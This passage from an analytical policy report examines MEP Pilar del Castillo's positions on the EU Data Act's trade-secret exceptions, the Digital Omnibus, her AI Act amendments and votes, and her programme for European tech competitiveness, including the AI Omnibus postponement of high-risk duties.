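The exceptional right to refuse gave the companies much of what they wanted, though in a narrower form. Their complaint about legal certainty still stands, because how likely and how serious the damage must be will remain unclear until authorities and courts have decided some cases. A mistaken disclosure is also hard to undo. The Act provides remedies against a recipient who misuses data, but they cannot erase what a competitor has learned about a design.

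The fear about supervision also had some basis. According to *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the German law that made the Federal Network Agency responsible for enforcing the Act took effect only on 30 May 2026, more than eight months after the Act began to apply.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the Commission reopened the compromise by proposing the Digital Omnibus, which is meant to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. A separate AI Omnibus amends the AI Act. Virkkunen, who had praised the compromise's balance in 2023, was by then the commissioner in charge of digital policy.

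The most disputed change to the Data Act would let a manufacturer refuse a data request where disclosure creates a "high risk of unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure" involving companies based in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection for trade secrets than the EU's. Current law already lets a manufacturer cite poor enforcement abroad, but only as evidence that it will suffer serious economic damage. Under the proposal, that risk would be enough. If the repair firm belonged to a group based in such a country, the packaging machine's manufacturer could refuse without showing that it would suffer such damage.

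There is a good reason for this, since a European judgment may be hard to enforce against a company with no presence in Europe. But the ground also covers protection that is merely "non-equivalent" to the EU's, which is a loose test. It could exclude European repair firms because of who owns them.

According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, public bodies would still be able to demand company data in a public emergency, but no longer for other tasks laid down by law, such as routine official statistics.

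The proposal would relax the switching duties for cloud services under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, if the provider has largely customised the service or is a smaller provider. Providers would not have to renegotiate these contracts before they expire, but they would still have to phase out switching charges.

The Omnibus would also merge three other laws into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Data Governance Act regulates intermediaries that help companies and individuals share data, the Open Data Directive covers the reuse of public-sector information, and the Free Flow of Non-Personal Data Regulation limits national rules that keep data inside one country. Fewer laws may be easier to navigate, but the Socialists and Democrats cautioned that the merger could leave the framework less coherent and supervisors'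 responsibilities unclear.

That warning appears in the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), which makes a broader criticism of the procedure. The Commission called its changes technical and did not carry out a full impact assessment, although some of them alter the substance of the law. The Commission expects the digital package to save at least EUR 5 billion by 2029, but the Delors Centre objects that it did not estimate the costs. For the trade-secret clause, the obvious missing cost is the loss of repairs and services when a manufacturer refuses to share the data.

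### The fight over the new ground for refusal

The governments disagreed about how strongly to protect trade secrets. Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Austria and Portugal were among those that wanted stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In June 2026, after the national ambassadors asked for more protection, the presidency of the Council of the European Union suggested easing the conditions for a refusal, according to a Council paper. Czechia objected that this would make the exceptions "widely applicable" and undermine the main principles of the Act.

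The presidency's text of 22 June kept the Commission's new ground. It added that the Commission should issue guidance on how to prove serious economic damage and on how well countries outside the EU enforce trade secret protections.

Simmons & Simmons report that some governments also considered the duty to notify the authority of every refusal "overly bureaucratic" and wanted to drop it. This would probably do more harm than it appears to, because the annual reports on refusals depend on those notifications, and without them it would be much harder to tell whether manufacturers were abusing the exception.

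Some business groups want much more. A statement published by SPCR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, calls for the Act to exclude trade secrets entirely, on the grounds that proving economic harm case by case creates legal uncertainty and undue burdens. A full exclusion would be simpler for manufacturers, but it would also bring back the original problem, because they could decide what data users get by labelling it a trade secret.

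Two of the parliamentary committees that advise on the proposal have moved in the opposite direction. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, wrote the draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee (European Parliament, 2026). He would delete the new ground and keep refusal as a last resort, after the parties have tried technical, organisational and contractual safeguards. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, went further in his draft for the internal market committee, which would forbid refusals based on "generalised assumptions" about a country or a company's owners and require authorities to review any refusal quickly. Both would also delete the new exemptions for cloud providers, partly because a provider could relabel a standard service as custom-made to escape the rules.

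The lead committees are ITRE and the civil liberties committee. ITRE's rapporteur is Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP. Table.Media's *Aura Salla is named rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported her appointment in February. Her counterpart is the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand.

Their joint draft report, dated 22 June, does not address trade secrets. Simmons & Simmons infer that both committees are content with the Commission's wording. That is plausible, since the wording stands unless someone amends it, but the two rapporteurs come from rival groups and may have left out what they could not agree on.

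The draft instead covers matters such as data intermediaries and oversight of the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It would also limit how long a company that digitises a public collection can keep exclusive rights to the result. In *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026), COMMUNIA welcomed that change but regretted that the rapporteurs had not defended the existing rules on open licences for public-sector information.

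### Where the proposal stands

The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, lists the protection of trade secrets among the position's main features and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's objections included the lack of an impact assessment and details of the cookie rules. The governments also rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

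Trilogues cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position. Rudl reported that the position was due in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. In December the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because of disagreements within the EPP. The confederation is lobbying for changes to the proposal, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed the pause.

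Del Castillo appears to have made no public comment on the Omnibus's changes to the Data Act, and it is unclear whether she has tabled amendments to them. An amendment from her could easily have gone unreported because, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, members have tabled more than 1,000 on the privacy provisions alone.

Her principle from 2023 fits best with Benifei's version, which keeps refusal as a last resort. That is only tentative evidence of her position, though, because she accepted refusal in exceptional cases in the 2023 trilogues, and Salla, from her own group, has so far left the Commission's new ground for refusal in place.

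## Her views on AI rules and European competitiveness

Del Castillo had a much smaller part in the AI Act than in the Data Act. The Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act were Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, and the ITRE committee only advised on it. Del Castillo tabled seven amendments there in 2022 and voted for the final text in 2024. Her documented statements on AI since then are mostly about how Europe can build and use more of it.

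### The AI Act and her amendments

The Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. DailyAI's *EU AI Act passes crucial vote and enters final stages of negotiations* (2023) lists four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable.** The Act bans a few uses outright. One example in SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics.
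- **High.** Companies can sell these systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but must meet duties on training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.
- **Limited.** The main duty is disclosure. People talking to a chatbot must be able to tell that it is a machine.
- **Minimal.** Spam filters and most other software face almost no new duties.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit these levels badly because people can use them for almost anything. The Parliament and the governments therefore added separate rules for them, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked.

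Del Castillo's amendments to the proposed AI Act date from 31 March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) lists them under her name, though members often table amendments jointly. They keep the risk-based structure and would mostly have made the duties for high-risk systems more flexible. One would have made the requirements for a high-risk system depend on the type of risk it poses.

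Her amendment on data quality had the strongest practical case. The Commission wanted the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", but hardly any large real-world dataset meets that standard. Del Castillo proposed reasonable procedures to reduce errors and gaps, where technically feasible and necessary to avoid harm. The final law keeps the Commission's goal but requires it only "to the best extent possible". This seems better than either earlier version. Under hers, a company that expected no harm could have decided not to clean its data, even though data errors are one reason such expectations turn out to be wrong.

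She also wanted to narrow the Commission's proposal that developers examine their data for any possible bias. Her amendment limited the search to biases likely to affect physical health and safety or cause illegal discrimination. The law has a similar limit, but it also covers biases that harm fundamental rights. This addition matters for, say, police software that is more likely to flag people because they attend protests, which may not violate any discrimination law.

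Not all her amendments would have reduced the burden on business. One would have extended the duty to run a quality management system from the developer of a high-risk AI system to the organisation using it, but the final law leaves that duty with the developer.

The amendment closest to the later debate on general-purpose models covered companies that put an AI system built for other uses to a high-risk use. Such a company would take on the developer's legal duties. For example, a hospital software firm that turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding which patients to treat first would be responsible for that tool. The final law has a comparable rule. This makes sense because the chatbot's developer may not know about the hospital, but the software firm cannot inspect or repair the underlying model. The law addresses this by also placing duties on the model's developer, which del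 Castillo's amendment did not do.

Del Castillo voted for the AI Act on 13 March 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024). It passed by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Her vote is weak evidence of her own opinion, because nearly all of her group, the EPP, voted the same way. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* counts 153 EPP members in favour, one against and four abstaining. The Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported, but how she voted then is unconfirmed.

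### What she has said about AI risks

In her March 2023 speech on the Data Act, del Castillo listed the AI Act, then still under negotiation, among the digital laws that she called "a great achievement for all the institutions". According to the European Parliament's transcript, she was speaking about Europe's "strategic sovereignty", which she described as largely the capacity to compete and innovate. She did not discuss the dangers that the AI Act is meant to reduce.

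When she mentions AI in her eleven plenary contributions in the Partei des Fortschritts collection, she presents it as a technology that Europe should develop and supply with data, networks and electricity. She does not discuss risk-based rules, general-purpose models or the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. However, the sample is small and leaves out the years when the Parliament negotiated the AI Act and her work on the special committee on AI, where such questions would have been more likely to arise.

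She also left the AI Act and severe risks out of her article in *Promoting excellence in the field of AI will strengthen Europe's potential* (2025), an issue of The European Files on AI and competitiveness. This is a little surprising, since several other contributors discussed the Act. Andreas Schwab, a German member of the EPP, warned in the same issue that general-purpose models could make biological weapons easier to obtain and that people might be unable to control the models. He supported the Act's extra duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities, strengthen cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Del Castillo belongs to the same group as Schwab, but that is not evidence that she shares his views.

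### The three pillars

Her positive case starts from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the former president of the European Central Bank delivered to the Commission in September 2024. In plenary on 17 September, she argued that Europe has to innovate to become productive, and has to become productive to compete. She agreed with Draghi that technology largely explains why productivity is lower in Europe than in the United States, and that the challenge is "existential", according to the EPP Group's *Pilar del Castillo* (2024).

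In the magazine article "Three Pillars for Europe's Tech Competitiveness", del Castillo turns this into a programme. The first pillar is digital innovation, meaning the development of AI, quantum computing and connected devices. She argues that these need much better networks, and cites a Commission estimate that Europe needs at least EUR 200 billion more for 5G and 6G coverage. She hoped that the Digital Networks Act, which the Commission had yet to propose, would help close the gap.

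Under the same heading she argues for edge computing, which processes data on or near the device that produces them. A camera checking parts on a production line can reject a faulty one faster if the images do not travel to a distant data centre, and the factory pays less to transmit them. Heavier computing still needs the cloud, so she wants both, with common technical standards for edge computing and an EU-wide policy on how public bodies buy cloud services.

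The second pillar is infrastructure, above all supercomputers and chips. Europe already had LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, and planned two "exascale" machines, capable of at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Del Castillo wants small companies and start-ups to have easier access to such computers. She credits part of the progress to the Digital Europe Programme and describes its EUR 7.5 billion as money for infrastructure such as supercomputing. The programme also pays for cybersecurity, training and the adoption of digital tools, so her description overstates the sum available for computers. On chips, she points to the EU Chips Act, which is meant to attract investment, expand production in Europe and give warning of shortages.

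The third pillar is skills. She gave more detail in a plenary speech in October 2024, calling for schools to teach programming from the start, more graduates in science and engineering, and guaranteed digital training throughout working life. The education measures would take years to have an effect. A child who began school that autumn will not reach the labour market until the late 2030s, so only training for existing workers could address the urgent need she describes.

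Besides the pillars, she lists access to industrial data and a single digital market with less bureaucracy. The obvious gap is private capital. She mentions public programmes and investment in chips, but does not explain who would finance a European AI company once it needed hundreds of millions of euros. The magazine's own editorial described lack of funding for start-ups as one of Europe's main problems, and Schwab, citing Draghi, wrote that private investment in AI was seven times higher in the United States.

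In December 2025 she told the plenary that AI, cloud services and data centres also need high-capacity electricity grids, but that more than 40% of Europe's networks are over forty years old. She complained that the capacity of Spain's cross-border power lines was equal to 3.6% of its generating capacity, against an EU target of 15% for 2030. She supported the Commission's plan for faster permits, more EU funding and priority cross-border lines, including one through the Pyrenees.

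There is good evidence that data centres can strain a national grid. Peter Weckesser of Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment for data centres, wrote in The European Files that they used 17% of Ireland's electricity in 2022, more than all the country's urban homes. Grids may be the item on del Castillo's list where the EU can do most, because cross-border lines need several governments to cooperate and no AI company can build them alone.

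### From industrial data to competitive AI

Del Castillo's most distinctive claim is that better access to data will make Europe more competitive in AI. In March 2023 she told the plenary that the development of AI and other technologies was "inextricably linked to the availability of data". In her 2025 article she added "in particular, industrial data". The general claim is true, since AI systems learn from data, but how much industrial data matter depends on the kind of AI.

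They matter a great deal for systems that predict machine failures, inspect products or manage energy use. Weckesser cites a Croatian heating utility that serves over 8,000 residents and uses AI to forecast demand and adjust production. Text from the internet could not replace the utility's own records. A model like this is small enough to train on modest hardware, so data and people who understand the equipment are likely to be scarcer than computing power.

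Even here, legal access is only a first step. To predict bearing failures, the repair firm that services the packaging machine needs readings from hundreds of machines, with a record of what went wrong in each. One factory's machine might have a bearing fail only once in several years, which is too little for a model to learn much from. The firm therefore has to persuade many factories to request their data and agree to this use. The manufacturer may already receive readings from every machine it has sold, an advantage the Data Act reduces but does not remove.

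Developers train general-purpose models, by contrast, mostly on text, computer code, images and other material that people have produced, and vibration readings from a factory add little to a model's ability to write or program. Computing power is a much more obvious constraint. A computer running at 10¹⁸ calculations a second and doing nothing else would need about 116 days to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. AI training can use less precise arithmetic, which the same chips perform faster, so the real time could be much shorter. But Europe's public supercomputers serve many researchers at once, and the largest models have gone well past the threshold.

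The industry's history also suggests that owning a lot of data is not the decisive advantage. OpenAI began without a search engine or social network to draw data from. It did need vast computing power, which Microsoft supplied along with much of the money.

Low adoption and a lack of skills are further constraints. The magazine's editorial put the share of small and medium-sized European companies using AI below 10%, and Dara Calleary, then an Irish minister, put it at 8%. Both figures are nearly two years old, and the share has probably risen since. A company that has no use for AI yet, or nobody who can operate it, will not benefit much from a right to more data.

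These figures do not separate the effect of data from the effects of capital, computing power and skills, so they cannot show which one holds Europe back most. They do suggest a narrower version of del Castillo's argument, in which industrial data could help European manufacturers and their suppliers use AI well in sectors where Europe is already strong, but would be unlikely to produce a European rival to the leading general-purpose models. Her own pillars partly recognise that data is not enough, since they also include supercomputers, chips and training.

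### Regulation, trust and market power

In another article in the same issue, Benifei rejects the idea that the AI Act obstructs innovation. He argues that people who claim this look at a few very successful companies from unregulated markets and ignore the accidents, lawsuits and violated rights. Consumers trust household appliances because a CE mark shows they meet EU safety rules, and he thinks AI will spread more widely if it earns the same trust. He adds that small companies get priority in regulatory "sandboxes", where they can test products under an authority's guidance, and that a single European law is easier to follow than different rules in each American state.

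Del Castillo does not claim in her article that the AI Act is an obstacle, so Benifei is not answering her directly. They agree on the value of one set of rules for the whole market but disagree about what will persuade companies to adopt AI. She expects better infrastructure and less red tape to persuade them, while he relies on trust, though he accepts that start-ups will also need investment and help with compliance.

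Benifei's argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose from a bad system. It is weaker for a factory using AI to schedule its own machines, because the factory can see whether the software works. He offers no evidence on how much distrust reduces adoption, and there could not yet be any on the Act's effect, because its duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply. His comparison with the CE mark also depends on technical standards for testing products, and the standards for AI were not ready.

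Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of Renew, sees market power as the problem. She argues that a few large companies dominated AI from the beginning because they controlled both the data and the cloud infrastructure. Their data improve their models, which attract more users, who generate more data. She wants European developers to have access to models they can modify, and competition authorities to act quickly against the dominant companies.

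This is a serious challenge to del Castillo's programme. A European company might obtain its machine data under the Data Act but then have to rent the computing power, and perhaps the model, from one of the same few providers, and much of the profit could go to that provider. The Data Act's rules on switching cloud providers help somewhat, and so might the edge computing that del Castillo favours. But cheaper switching is of limited use if the only realistic alternatives are other large American companies.

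Yon-Courtin overstates the large companies' lead by calling it "insurmountable". OpenAI's rise shows a newcomer can overtake them in building models, although its dependence on Microsoft supports her point about cloud infrastructure. Her argument about computing is stronger than her argument about data.

### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, is the easiest AI policy to compare with del Castillo's call to cut bureaucracy. Its rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main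 duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
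- AI in machinery has to comply only with the safety rules for that sector, which must provide equivalent protection.
- An AI function that merely assists the user or improves performance does not bring a product under the high-risk duties if its failure would endanger nobody.
- Some relief for small companies now extends to slightly larger ones.
- The Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

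The many abstentions came mostly from the right. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* counts 62 from the European Conservatives and Reformists and 51 from the Patriots for Europe, while The Left cast more than half of the votes against. French members were unusually reluctant to support the text. Seven voted for it and 57 abstained, including most of those in Renew and the Socialists, according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*. In del Castillo's group, the EPP, 167 members voted in favour, one abstained and 16 did not vote. She was therefore probably in favour, but her individual vote is unconfirmed.

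She had welcomed the "omnibus", a single proposal that amends several existing laws, as the way to act quickly. In February 2025 she told the plenary that companies needed immediate relief from bureaucracy and that ordinary legislation was too slow to provide it. On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission published its digital package, she said the package must help to accelerate innovation and competitiveness. She mentioned AI only as one of the subjects it covered.

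Most of that speech was about data, and in it she commented on the Digital Omnibus's change to the protection of trade secrets. She did not oppose stronger protection against companies from countries with weaker laws, but she insisted that users' right to the data from their own devices must remain intact. She regards that right as the key to the whole Data Act. She did not say whether the Commission's wording meets that condition.

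The AI Omnibus only partly fits her call for less bureaucracy. Removing duplicate rules for machinery is clearly the kind of change she asked for, but postponing the high-risk duties leaves companies with nearly the same paperwork at a later date. The postponement is also hard to reconcile with the emphasis on predictable rules in her telecoms work. A company that prepared for August 2026 has already spent money that a less careful competitor can put off spending.

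The main argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Standards specify how to measure accuracy and what to document, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Without them, each company has to interpret the law for itself, which is hardest for small firms without a legal department. The authorities checking their work would also have had to interpret the law without standards.

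However, people whose job or loan applications go through such systems must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections. The delay also gives companies more time to bring high-risk systems to market before the duties begin. Those systems will stay largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

On balance, a single delay is defensible, because duties that nobody knows how to meet would protect people poorly. The fixed dates are also better than the Commission's proposal, under which the duties would have started once the Commission decided the standards were ready, or on those same dates at the latest. A second delay would be much harder to justify, because it would give companies reason to stop preparing. The delay does not affect the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which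 have applied since August 2025.
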